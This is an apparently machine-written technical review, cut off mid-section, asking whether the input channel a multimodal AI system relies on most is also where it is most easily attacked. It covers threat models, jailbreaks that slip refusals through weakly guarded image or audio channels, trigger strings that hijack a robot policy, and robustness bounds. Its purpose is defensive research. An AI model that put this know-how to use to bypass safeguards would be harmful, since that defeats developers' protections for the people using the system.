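# Modality Dominance as a Predictor of Where Multimodal AI Systems Can Be Attacked

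## Dominance, attackability and the claims to be tested

A multimodal AI system produces a single output from more than one kind of input, such as camera images, text, sound or sensor readings. Each kind is a modality, or channel, with its own route into the model. Engineers usually add a channel because it carries information that the others lack, yet in many finished systems the output depends mostly on one channel. Researchers call this modality dominance. It matters to defenders because an attacker has to choose which channel to attack. If attacks succeed mostly through the dominant channel, defenders could use a fairly easy measurement of dominance to decide which channels to protect and perhaps which ones need no protection.

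### A robot with two inputs

Take a robot arm on a kitchen counter. A camera supplies a stream of images, and a person types an instruction asking it to put the red block in the bowl. The program that turns images and instruction into motor commands is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences for such robots, divide the program into three parts. A visual encoder, which is a network pretrained on captioned pictures, cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A language backbone, which is a large language model, takes those vectors together with vectors for the words of the instruction and computes a joint representation. An action decoder converts that representation into movement. Li and colleagues write the whole policy as a conditional probability:

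$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid v_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $v_{\le t}$ the images up to that time, $s_{\le t}$ the readings from the robot's own joints up to that time (a third channel, which some models lack), and $l$ the typed instruction. The instruction has no time index because, unlike the images, which change at every step, it stays the same for the whole task.

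Fusion is the point where the channels meet. In a VLA it happens inside the backbone through attention, the operation by which a network computes each vector as a weighted mix of the others. The channels supply very different numbers of vectors. *Physical AI* (2026) puts one camera image at a few hundred, and a short instruction adds perhaps a dozen. This design does not guarantee that both channels will affect the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two current robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and notes that neither has a dedicated component for linking words to objects in view, so any such link has to be learned in training. A robot may therefore reach for the red block because the sentence names it, or because its training demonstrations in that kitchen always began with the red block, and an observer usually could not tell which.

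The other systems that researchers attack also have encoders that feed a point of fusion. The simplest is the fusion classifier. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes its common form, in which each channel has its own encoder, the resulting vectors are joined end to end, and a linear layer turns the joined vector into a score for each label. Such a model might use the picture and soundtrack of a video clip to identify the instrument being played. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text; most VLAs are vision-language models with an action decoder attached. An audio-language model has a sound encoder instead of an image encoder. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats this pairing of a pretrained encoder with a language model as one architecture that developers have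 extended from images to video, audio and other data. Omni-modal models, which *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies, accept text, images and sound together. Unlike the classifier, many of the systems built on language models are also trained to refuse certain requests.

### Reliance and dominance

Reliance is how much a model's output depends on a given channel, as found by a stated measurement. The measurement must be stated because researchers use several methods (setting channels in conflict, removing one, or reading the model's internal attention), and the results may not agree. Dominance is when the output follows one channel much more than the others. Researchers also use other terms. *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists "modality collapse" and the "greedy" nature of learning alongside modality dominance,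 while Yang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues write of modality preference.

Dominance is easy to confuse with competence. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) distinguishes the channel a model follows when channels disagree from the channel on which it performs best alone. For example, a video classifier might identify instruments better by sound than by sight but still follow the picture when the two conflict. Dominance can also be confused with attention. Wu and colleagues define text dominance by the attention each text token receives relative to each non-text token, but they warn that attention is not a causal measure of importance. Calling a model text-dominant is therefore too vague unless one also states how dominance was measured.

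Reliance is also nearly always an average over ordinary inputs, and attackers aren't limited to those. Suppose that rewording the instruction alters the robot's movement in 1% of trials and swapping the picture alters it in 90%, so reliance on the camera is far higher. If one odd phrase that no normal user would type still sends the arm off the counter every time, the instruction is highly vulnerable to attack. Attackers exploit worst-case sensitivity, which is the largest change in output that an allowed change to one channel can cause. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) illustrates how badly averages can miss it. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone deliberately searching for it may find it.

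### Why attackability needs fixed conditions

Attackability is how often, and with how much effort, an attacker with stated access reaches a stated goal through a given channel. Success ranges from impossible for an attacker who may alter nothing to nearly certain for one who may rewrite every pixel and so show the robot any scene. Attackability is therefore defined only under what security researchers call a threat model, which specifies the attacker's access, allowed changes and goal. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

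An attacker's access includes what they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and use its gradients to work out how to alter an input to shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only observe outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, also recognises "gray-box" cases in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights.

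Access also depends on which channels an attacker can reach, and a fragile channel may be out of a particular attacker's reach. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who can submit queries to a system from those who can only alter material, such as a web page, that the system will later process. In the kitchen, these two kinds of access use different channels. The owner types the instructions, but any visitor can leave a printed sheet in view of the camera.

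The allowed change is harder to fix, at least when the aim is to compare channels. Carlini and colleagues define robustness through the worst loss that an attacker can cause within a budget. Restricted to one channel $m$, their expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'_m:\; D_m(x_m,\,x'_m)\,\le\,\epsilon_m} L\big(f(x'_m,\, x_{\text{rest}}),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the original input on that channel, $x'_m$ the altered one, $x_{\text{rest}}$ the untouched channels, $y$ the correct output and $L$ a penalty for being wrong. $D_m$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon_m$ the most distance the attacker may use. An alternative definition asks for the smallest distance at which an attack works. Both are clear for a single channel. Across channels they run into trouble, because $D_m$ for an image might be the largest change to any pixel, while for a sentence it might be the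 number of words replaced, and no exchange rate connects the two. A researcher who reports that images are easier to attack than text has picked a rate, openly or not. It is possible to match the budgets by what a bystander would notice, or by what one particular attacker could physically do, and the ranking may depend on the choice.

Claims about attackability also need to state how much effort an attack takes. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines an attacker's capability partly by computational effort, alongside knowledge and constraints. Two channels with the same attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the goal) are not equally attackable if one takes a single try and the other ten thousand.

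### Three goals

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, March 2026) expresses the attacker's goals as different optimisation problems over the same set of allowed changes.

- **Making the system fail.** The attacker seeks the change that moves the output furthest from the correct one. Any wrong output will do, so the robot may drop the block anywhere.
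- **Steering it to a chosen result.** The attacker names an output in advance and seeks the change that brings the model closest to it. The robot has to put the block where the attacker wants it.
- **Bypassing a refusal.** The attacker seeks the change that makes forbidden output most likely. A successful input of this kind is a jailbreak: the robot, asked to strike someone, complies where it would otherwise have declined.

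With access and allowed change held fixed, steering a system to a particular wrong result is at least as hard as making it fail, because every such steered run is also a failed run. Bypassing a refusal has no fixed place in this ordering. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as "misuse enablement", separately from violations of a system's integrity. This goal requires a system that can refuse, so it does not apply to a classifier that names instruments. Its difficulty also depends on safeguard coverage, meaning how far developers have applied safety training and filters to inputs through a given channel. Jain and colleagues observe that this protection is commonly strongest for text. A channel could therefore offer the easiest way past a refusal even if it has little weight in the model's ordinary decisions, and a success rate that pools the three goals would hide this.

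### The two claims

The concentration claim is that attacks succeed most through the dominant channel. To test it on one model, a researcher uses a stated measurement to establish which channel dominates, fixes the attacker's goal and access, makes the allowed changes to each channel as comparable as possible, and attacks each channel separately with similar effort. The claim is false for that model if another channel gives a higher success rate, or the same rate with less effort. One such model refutes the claim as a universal rule. A weaker claim would be enough for a defender, namely that across many models, the ranking of channels by reliance predicts their ranking by attackability better than guessing does. A collection of models in which the two rankings are unrelated or reversed would refute this weaker claim.

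The redundancy claim is that defences on the non-dominant channels add nothing. To test this, the researcher protects the dominant channel, measures how often the best available attack succeeds, then protects the remaining channels too and measures again. If the success rate drops, the claim is false for that model. The attacker must know about the defences and be free to switch channels. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluation against attackers who do not adapt to be of very limited use. Here it would also be misleading, because if the attacker kept attacking a protected camera, any defence of the instruction would appear to make no difference.

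The concentration claim does not imply the redundancy claim. Suppose attacks on the robot succeed 90% of the time through the camera and 40% through the instruction, so that the concentration claim holds. If a defence then cuts the camera figure to 5%, the best remaining attack is through the instruction, at 40%, and defending the instruction matters more than it did before. The redundancy claim is true only if the non-dominant channels are almost impossible to attack by themselves and contribute nothing to attacks that alter several channels at once. Because of such combined attacks, Vassilev and colleagues warn that mitigations built only around single-channel changes are unlikely to be robust.

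### Rival predictions

Yang and colleagues supply the main argument for concentration. They describe training as settling on whichever channel gives a reliable answer soonest, then learning less from the others. The finished model gives the preferred channel more weight, which amplifies any change on that channel, including an attacker's. From a lower bound on the size of change that can alter a classification, they conclude that attacks on the preferred channel can be the most effective if that channel is also vulnerable, meaning that small changes to its input can produce large changes in its encoded form. To apply the argument, a defender has to measure both the model's reliance on a channel and that channel's vulnerability.

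Jain and colleagues make nearly the opposite prediction. They argue that when a model relies heavily on one channel, it stops checking the channels against each other. The model may then fail to reconcile misleading content from a secondary channel with the signal that drives its decision, which makes it more susceptible to attacks that "exploit underweighted modalities". The only support cited in their survey is a study by Deng and colleagues, which found that several vision-language models are biased toward text. The step from that bias to successful attacks through images is Jain and colleagues' own inference. It is also unclear why such attacks would work, since content on a channel that barely affects the output should barely affect it when an attacker writes the content. The channel's weight may be low on average but high for particular inputs, or safeguards may cover the neglected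 channel poorly. Jain and colleagues do not choose between these explanations. In their next paragraph, on unequal vulnerability, they allow that fusion may give some channels more weight and so let those channels dominate joint decisions, which is closer to Yang and colleagues' mechanism.

The two predictions concern somewhat different systems and attacker goals. Yang and colleagues analyse classifiers and small numerical changes that cause a wrong label. Jain and colleagues consider systems built on language models, where the attacker may want a jailbreak or control over what the system does next. Both could be right for their own systems and goals, in which case no single rule would link reliance to attackability. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) offers a third position, that a worst-case input on any one channel can outweigh the others and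 make the model fail. If that holds generally, reliance would matter little, and every channel would need protection whichever one dominates.

### Which evidence bears on the question

Mathematical analysis can show what follows from a model's structure, and therefore whether to expect concentration, but its conclusions apply only to models with that structure. A lower bound on the change needed for a successful attack guarantees that smaller changes will fail, but it does not show that larger ones will succeed.

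Measurements of reliance show which channel dominates, but not whether a channel can be attacked. Both claims need these measurements to identify the channel they refer to. The direct test of concentration is to attack each channel of the same model in turn, although attack budgets are hard to match across channels. These experiments can show that a channel is attackable but not that it is safe, since a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor.

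Most published attacks go through one channel, or one combination of channels, so they cannot be used to rank the channels by attackability. Counting the attacks on each channel does not give a ranking either, because the counts reflect where researchers have looked, which depends on convenience as well as weakness. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and only 7 use no visual input. Images, for example, are convenient to attack because their data is continuous and gradient methods apply directly, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

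Studies of defences are relevant to the redundancy claim if they protect one channel and then let the attacker move to another. Disclosed cases in deployed products can prove what laboratory work cannot, that an attack worked with the access an outsider actually had. However, these cases don't include the number of failed attempts and seldom include a measurement of reliance, so they can show that a neglected channel was open to attack but not how often neglected channels are open.

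## What the mathematics of fusion predicts

The argument for concentration rests on a lower bound that Yang and colleagues prove for the fusion classifier. Their short derivation identifies the properties that make a channel weak, only some of which would appear in a measurement of reliance.

### Margins, weights and slopes

Take the instrument classifier, with a video clip's soundtrack as channel 1 and its picture as channel 2. Suppose the clip shows a violin, the classifier gets it right, and the runner-up label is "cello". With $\phi^{(m)}$ for the encoder of channel $m$ and $x^{(m)}$ for its input, the choice between violin ($y$) and cello ($j$) depends only on the gap between the scores that the final linear layer gives them:

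$$G(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{2}\big(W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\big)\,\phi^{(m)}(x^{(m)}) + \beta$$

Here $W_y^{(m)}$ is the row of weights that links channel $m$ to the label $y$, and the bias $\beta$ is the difference between the constants the layer adds to the two scores. Violin scores higher than cello as long as $G$ is positive.

Yang and colleagues split each channel's term into two factors:

$$c^{(m)} = \big\|W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\big\|, \qquad \zeta^{(m)} = \frac{\big(W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\big)\,\phi^{(m)}(x^{(m)})}{c^{(m)}}$$

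The margin $\zeta$ measures how far a channel's encoded input lies on the violin side of the line between the two labels, and it is negative when the input lies on the cello side. The integration factor $c$ is how much each unit of that margin counts in the joint decision. The gap is $G = c^{(1)}\zeta^{(1)} + c^{(2)}\zeta^{(2)} + \beta$.

The last quantity is the Lipschitz constant $\tau^{(m)}$, which limits how fast a margin can change. It is the smallest number for which the margin never changes by more than $\tau^{(m)}$ times the distance the input moves. For a smooth function, it equals the steepest slope over the allowed inputs (reviewed in Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

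### How far one channel has to move

Suppose an attacker can alter only the soundtrack. To turn violin into cello, they have to bring $G$ down to zero. The picture's term and the bias stay as they were, so the whole fall has to come from the soundtrack's margin:

$$G(x) = c^{(1)}\big[\zeta^{(1)}(x^{(1)}) - \zeta^{(1)}(x'^{(1)})\big] \;\le\; c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}\,\big\|x^{(1)} - x'^{(1)}\big\|$$

Dividing gives the smallest change that could possibly work:

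$$\big\|x^{(1)} - x'^{(1)}\big\| \;\ge\; \frac{G(x)}{\eta^{(1)}}, \qquad \eta^{(1)} = c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}$$

The fraction is the guaranteed radius, so any attack that changes the soundtrack by less than this fails. The formula for the picture has the same numerator, but its denominator is $\eta^{(2)}$, so the channel with the larger $\eta$ has the weaker guarantee. If the attacker can alter both channels, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{(\eta^{(1)})^2 + (\eta^{(2)})^2}$.

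Wentao Zhang, Yutong Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGG*, prove a closely related result for the same kind of classifier. Their one-channel radius is half the gap divided by the channel's sensitivity. The extra factor of two arises because they bound each label's score separately, so the violin score could fall by the maximum while the cello score rises by the maximum.

For example, let $c = (2, 1)$, $\zeta = (3, 2)$ and $\beta = 0$. The gap is $2\times3 + 1\times2 = 8$. The soundtrack contributes 6 of this, so it dominates. Only the Lipschitz constants differ between the two rows below.

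| $\tau$ | $\eta$ | Radius, soundtrack only | Radius, picture only | Radius, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 8 | 3.6 |
| (1, 4) | (2, 4) | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |

When both channels' margins have equal slopes, the dominant channel has the weaker guarantee, as the concentration claim predicts. When the picture's margin can change four times as fast, the picture has the weaker guarantee instead, although the model weighs the evidence in this clip exactly as before. The guarantee therefore depends on both dominance and slope. A channel with twice the weight has the weaker guarantee only if the other channel's margin is less than twice as steep as its own.

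The sum also has no lower limit on any one term. This is consistent with the finding in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* that a single altered channel can outweigh two clean ones.

### Weight, contribution and reliance

A defender can't determine dominance from $c$ alone. Doubling an encoder's output and halving the weights that follow it halves $c$ and doubles both $\zeta$ and $\tau$, but changes no decisions. It also leaves $c\zeta$ and $c\tau$ unchanged. The product $c\zeta$ is the channel's contribution to the gap, which is roughly what a researcher measures by removing the channel, and $c\tau$ is $\eta$. The channel that contributes more is not always the weaker one, because a channel's own margin has no influence on which channel is weaker. In the example, the soundtrack contributes three times as much as the picture, but it is the weaker channel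 only while the picture's ratio of $\tau$ to $\zeta$ is less than three times the soundtrack's. The picture's ratio is 1.5 times the soundtrack's in the first row and 6 times in the second.

Vulnerability does concentrate in the dominant source when the slopes are equal by construction. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyse a linear model with two sources, each carrying some private information and a copy of some shared information. Any division of the shared weight between the two copies gives perfect predictions on clean data. Suppose that each private weight is 1, that the shared weight is 10, and that training puts 1 of it on the first source and 9 on the second. A one-unit error in both the private and shared information from the first source then shifts the prediction by 2, while the same error in the second shifts it by 10. Two models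 that are equally accurate on clean data can therefore have different weak sources, and in each model the weak source is the one it relies on more.

The slopes are not equal in trained networks. Wentao Zhang and colleagues estimated the encoders' Lipschitz constants at 8.74 for audio and 6.31 for vision in a model with standard training on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of short clips of people playing instruments and doing other audible things. Yang and colleagues' models also relied more on audio on that dataset. Since audio had both the steeper slope and the greater influence on the models, we can't tell which of the two made attacks on audio succeed.

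The derivation does not link a channel's weight to its slope. Training can favor a channel regardless of how steep its encoder is, so a model may come to rely on a fragile channel or a sturdy one. Favoring one channel also reduces the radius of every channel. If the model stops learning from the picture early, the picture's margin stays small and the shared numerator is smaller. If the picture's margin had been 4 instead of 2, the gap would have been 10, and the one-channel radii in the first row would have been 5 and 10.

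### VARMAT's estimate of vulnerability

Lipschitz constants are expensive to compute, so a cheaper estimate taken at the input itself is attractive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, build a training method called VARMAT around one. Their attacker alters the encoded features $x_m$ of a channel instead of the raw input, by at most a fraction $\lambda$ of the features' own norm (their overall size). A small change $\delta$ raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient. The largest rise is therefore about

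$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_m \approx \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\big\|\,\big\|x_m\big\|$$

The vulnerability estimate is the gradient norm times the feature norm. A single forward and backward pass through the model supplies both.

This resembles a measure of how much the model relies on a channel, but reliance also depends on the gradient's direction relative to the features. Setting a channel's features to zero is the change $\delta = -x_m$, which to a first approximation changes the loss by an amount equal in size to the inner product of the gradient and the features. That inner product can be much smaller than the product of their norms, and never larger. If the features are $(3, 4)$ and the gradient is $(4, -3)$, both norms are 5 and their product is 25, but the inner product is zero. Deleting the channel then has no first-order effect, while an attacker who moves the features the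 same distance along the gradient raises the loss by 25 to first order. On this approximation, a channel whose removal matters a lot must have a high vulnerability estimate, but a channel whose removal changes nothing may have one too.

The estimate has two weaknesses. A model can lower its estimated vulnerability just by shrinking its features, because the attacker's allowance is proportional to their size. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained models to minimise the product. On CMU-MOSEI, a set of video clips labelled for sentiment, these models kept 73–76% robust accuracy under strong attacks on the features but only 3–30% under attacks on the raw inputs. The approximation also assumes small changes, but a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the strongest setting in their tests, lets the attacker move the features by half their size.

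### Average and worst-case dependence

Both $\eta$ and VARMAT's estimate describe an attacker who chooses the best direction. Most measurements of reliance use ordinary or random changes, which have far less effect. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain why in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. An attacker who can shift each number in an input by a small amount chooses the sign of each shift so that the effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$ for deliberate shifts, and typically to $\sqrt{d}$ for random ones. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, a deliberate change has nearly 400 times the effect of a typical random one.

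The difference can be larger still when the model is far from linear. Consider a robot policy that ignores every ordinary instruction but reacts to a small set $S$ of strange strings:

$$f(v, l) = \begin{cases} g(v) & \text{if } l \notin S \\ k(v) & \text{if } l \in S \end{cases}$$

The movement depends only on the images $v$ unless the instruction $l$ belongs to $S$. Let $q$ be the probability that a user types a member of $S$. If a researcher swaps one randomly drawn instruction for another, the movement changes in at most a fraction $2q$ of trials. When $q$ is tiny, this looks like no dependence on the instruction. VARMAT's estimate would also be zero, because the policy is locally constant around every ordinary instruction. The worst-case change in movement is the full difference between $g$ and $k$, which has no limit.

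A small $q$ makes the strings hard to find. An attacker who guesses by sampling ordinary instructions needs about $1/q$ attempts. One with white-box access may need far fewer, and anyone who already knows a string needs only one. Low average dependence can therefore make a first attack harder, but it gives no protection once a string is known.

### When the redundancy claim follows

In the additive classifier, the picture's guaranteed radius is infinite only if $\eta^{(2)} = 0$. This requires either that the weights on the picture are identical for violin and cello, or that the encoder returns the same margin for every picture. If $\eta^{(2)}$ is positive, the radius is finite and the guarantee does not cover larger changes to the picture.

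A finite radius doesn't prove that an attack exists. Suppose the picture's margin can never go below −2. Changing the picture alone can then reduce the gap only to $6 - 2 = 4$, so it can't change the prediction from violin to cello. Defending the picture is still useful, because an attacker who controls both channels can use the picture to halve the gap, which cuts the soundtrack's guaranteed radius from 4 to 2. For another clip with the same picture but a starting gap of only 3, changing the picture alone could flip the prediction.

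If $f(v, l) = f(v, l')$ for every $v$ and every allowed pair $l, l'$, then altering the instruction has no effect, alone or combined with other changes, so defences on the instruction are redundant whatever the attacker's goal. If the equality fails even once, that conclusion no longer follows. The defences might still be redundant, for instance because the changed output is harmless, but someone has to test this against real attacks.

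Sampling cannot prove the equality. If 3,000 random swaps produce no change, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of swaps of that kind would produce one, but learns nothing about other kinds. Restricting the channel makes the problem easier, because an engineer who replaces free text with a menu of twenty commands can try all twenty on any given image.

### Where the assumptions fail

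The derivation requires each margin to depend on its own channel only. Yang and colleagues extend it to models that mix channels earlier by adding cross terms. Write $\tau^{(12)}$ for how fast the soundtrack's margin can change when the picture changes, and $\tau^{(22)}$ for the picture's effect on its own margin. The picture's sensitivity becomes

$$\eta^{(2)} = c^{(1)}\tau^{(12)} + c^{(2)}\tau^{(22)}$$

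With $c = (2, 1)$, $\tau^{(12)} = 2$ and $\tau^{(22)} = 1$, this comes to 5, and the picture's radius falls to 1.6. The picture has little weight of its own but acts through the soundtrack's weight. This is one way Jain and colleagues' prediction about underweighted channels could come true.

Systems built on language models mix channels at every layer. They use transformers, which are attention-based networks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that transformers fall outside their assumption. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded, so the guaranteed radius would be zero for every channel. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the constant for bounded inputs grows at most with the square root of the sequence length. That limit applies to the whole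 sequence, image and text vectors together, and does not rank the channels. The formula for $\eta$ is therefore at best a guide to what to measure in robot policies and vision-language models.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) obtains a guarantee for any form of fusion by changing how the system decides. The system draws many random samples of the elements in each channel, such as pixels and audio frames, classifies each sample and takes a vote. An attack cannot change the votes from samples that contain no altered element. If $q$ is the share of such samples, the winning label survives whenever its lead in vote share is at least about $2(1-q)$. Suppose an attacker alters 10 of 10,000 pixels and each sample contains 100 pixels. Then $q$ is about 0.90 and a lead of 0.2 is enough. If the attacker instead alters 10 of 100 audio frames and each sample contains 10 frames, $q$ is about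 0.33 and no lead is enough. The guarantee does not depend on how much the model relies on each channel, because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every affected sample produces a vote for the attacker's label.

Even where the additive formula applies, it gives only lower bounds. If the guaranteed radii are 4 and 2, the smallest successful attacks could still be at distances 5 and 9, which would reverse the ranking. The looseness of the bounds depends on the estimate of $\tau$. Luo and colleagues describe a trade-off among the available methods: multiplying the constants of the separate layers is quick but can overstate the total, sampling gives closer estimates without a guarantee, and exact methods require a lot of computation and cover only certain networks.

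Comparing radii also assumes that a unit of change means the same thing on both channels. In the second row of the table, the picture was weaker, with a radius of 2. If its pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an engineer rescales them to run from 0 to 255, the radius becomes 510 and the picture looks far stronger, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. Researchers settle this by convention. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) applies the same numerical limits to images, video, audio and point clouds. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* sets limits of 8/256 for video frames, 0.8 for audio and one replaced word per sentence in its experiments.

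Vulnerability can also depend on the size of the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in common untrained networks, the damage an attacker can do with a fixed limit on the change to each input value grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. They find that this growth persists after ordinary training. The same reasoning predicts no growth if the limit applies to the total Euclidean distance instead. A high-resolution camera could therefore look much more vulnerable than a handful of joint readings under a per-value limit, but no more vulnerable under a Euclidean limit.

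The mathematics fits text worst, because the smallest possible change to text is replacing a character or a word. For this reason, Yang and colleagues ran gradient attacks only on the images in Food101, a dataset of food pictures with text, even though removing the text did far more damage. Even if distance is measured between word vectors, the nearest permitted substitute may lie outside the guaranteed radius.

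Finally, the bound on changing a label can also describe steering the model toward a chosen label, because $c$, $\zeta$ and $\tau$ all depend on the rival label $j$. An attacker may find it easier to change "violin" to "cello" through the soundtrack but to "drum" through the picture. If the attacker accepts any error, a defender has to compute the radius for every rival label and keep the smallest.

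This analysis is harder to apply to refusals. One could treat "comply" and "refuse" as two labels, but the comparison between channels assumed the same gap $G$ in both numerators. If safeguards cover typed requests better than requests in images, the gap depends on which channel carries the request. The gap may then be almost zero for a channel with a small $\eta$.

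## How reliance on a channel is measured, and where the measures disagree

Researchers determine which channel dominates a model in five main ways. They remove or corrupt a channel, give channels conflicting information, average a channel's effect over combinations of channels, examine the model's attention, or intervene on its internal activations. These methods measure different quantities, and their results can differ on which channel is dominant in the same model.

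### Removing or corrupting a channel

The simplest test is to remove a channel, such as the typed instruction to a robot policy, and measure how much worse the model does. Most models still require some input in that channel, so the researcher has to substitute something, such as black frames or silence, and the result depends on the choice. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, studied nine models that write captions for video with sound. They tracked each word's logit, the raw score a model gives a word before it turns scores into probabilities. In two versions of the model MiniCPM-o, silencing the soundtrack raised the average score of words that described sounds or their sources, so silence was not a neutral substitute.

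Removing a channel can also hide reliance on it, because the other channels may compensate. Cascone and colleagues split each logit into contributions from video, sound and text. When they silenced the clips given to the model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio contribution to words naming a sound's source fell by 0.66, but the video contribution rose by 0.69. The total logit barely changed, so a plain removal test would have shown no reliance on audio.

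An attacker usually replaces content instead of deleting it, and a false signal may do more harm than a missing one. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests this with 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, each available as a video, a sound and a written description. Human annotators identified them from any single channel 93–95% of the time, so no channel was much easier than another. Each of the benchmark's 255 questions requires a model to recognise the object and recall a fact about it. Every question appears under all eight combinations of intact and replaced channels, where a replaced channel presents a different object. The benchmark does this with both recorded and AI-generated media, for a total of 4,080 instances.

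Across ten models, replacing only the text reduced accuracy by about 22% relative to clean inputs. Replacing only the video reduced it by 7%, and replacing only the sound by at most 1%. These are averages for generated media, and the averages for recorded media were nearly the same. By this measure text dominates, although people found the three channels about equally informative. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge one confound, that the text descriptions are whole narrative passages and may give a model richer cues than the clips do.

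A drop in accuracy also measures only net damage. If a new soundtrack turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoid this by counting changed answers. They also perturb only the channel that the task does not need, such as by putting a misleading description in front of an image-classification question, so any change shows influence that the channel should not have had. Among the 15 models they tested, misleading text caused a severe collapse on visual tasks, while irrelevant images did noticeable but smaller damage to text tasks.

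### Setting channels in conflict

In a conflict test, each channel supports a different answer, and the researcher counts how often the model gives each one. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions and asked four vision-language models to report either the image or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image even when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL often reported the caption when asked about images from the CIFAR datasets, but was fairly balanced on the other three datasets. The measured preference therefore varied with both the model and the dataset.

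Part of the variation comes from difficulty. A model may follow the text because it prefers text, or because the text in that test is easier to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, separated the two by varying the difficulty of image and text independently. They showed six models one channel at a time and computed the entropy of the answer, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over several. With $H^{(t)}$ for the text's entropy and $H^{(v)}$ for the image's, the relative uncertainty is

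$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,\big(H^{(t)} - H^{(v)}\big)}{H^{(t)} + H^{(v)}}$$

In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text's uncertainty relative to the image's rose. Zhang and colleagues define a model's inherent preference as its balance point, the relative uncertainty at which it follows each channel half the time. A model with a balance point of −1 treats the channels equally only when the text is much less uncertain than the image, for instance with entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, so it prefers images. The balance point can disagree with a simple count of how often a model follows each channel. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL did because the images in that dataset were easier for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images as measured by balance point.

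This matters for security because an attacker can choose how clear the false content is. A model that relies more on images overall could still follow a short, unambiguous false sentence when the picture is blurred or crowded.

A conflict test can also show whether a model fails to read the losing channel or reads it and overrides it. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge a speaker's sentiment from the words, voice and face in video clips. They then picked out the test clips where the words pointed to the wrong sentiment and the voice or face to the right one. Depending on the dataset, the model got 17–59% of these clips right with all channels present, and the same model got 63–87% right with the text removed. It could read the other channels, but the words overrode them. A removal test run on these clips alone would give text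 a negative contribution to accuracy, even though the text was deciding many of the answers.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models that had not been trained on the task. On 620 clips with misleading words, adding the transcript to a muted video lowered the accuracy of three vision-language models by 46–53 percentage points. But the sample is far from random, because a clip was kept only if most of a panel of text-only language models misread its transcript. Reversing a text-only model's answers therefore scores 94.4% without any video or audio. The experiment shows how strongly words can override other evidence, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. A high score on these clips also would not prove that a model had used the video or audio.

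### Shapley values

Removal tests compare the full input with the input minus one channel. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, also count what a channel adds when other channels are missing. Let $v(S)$ be the model's accuracy when only the channels in $S$ are intact. For a classifier with a picture $p$ and a soundtrack $s$, the soundtrack's Shapley value is

$$\phi_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{s\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{p,s\}) - v(\{p\})\big]$$

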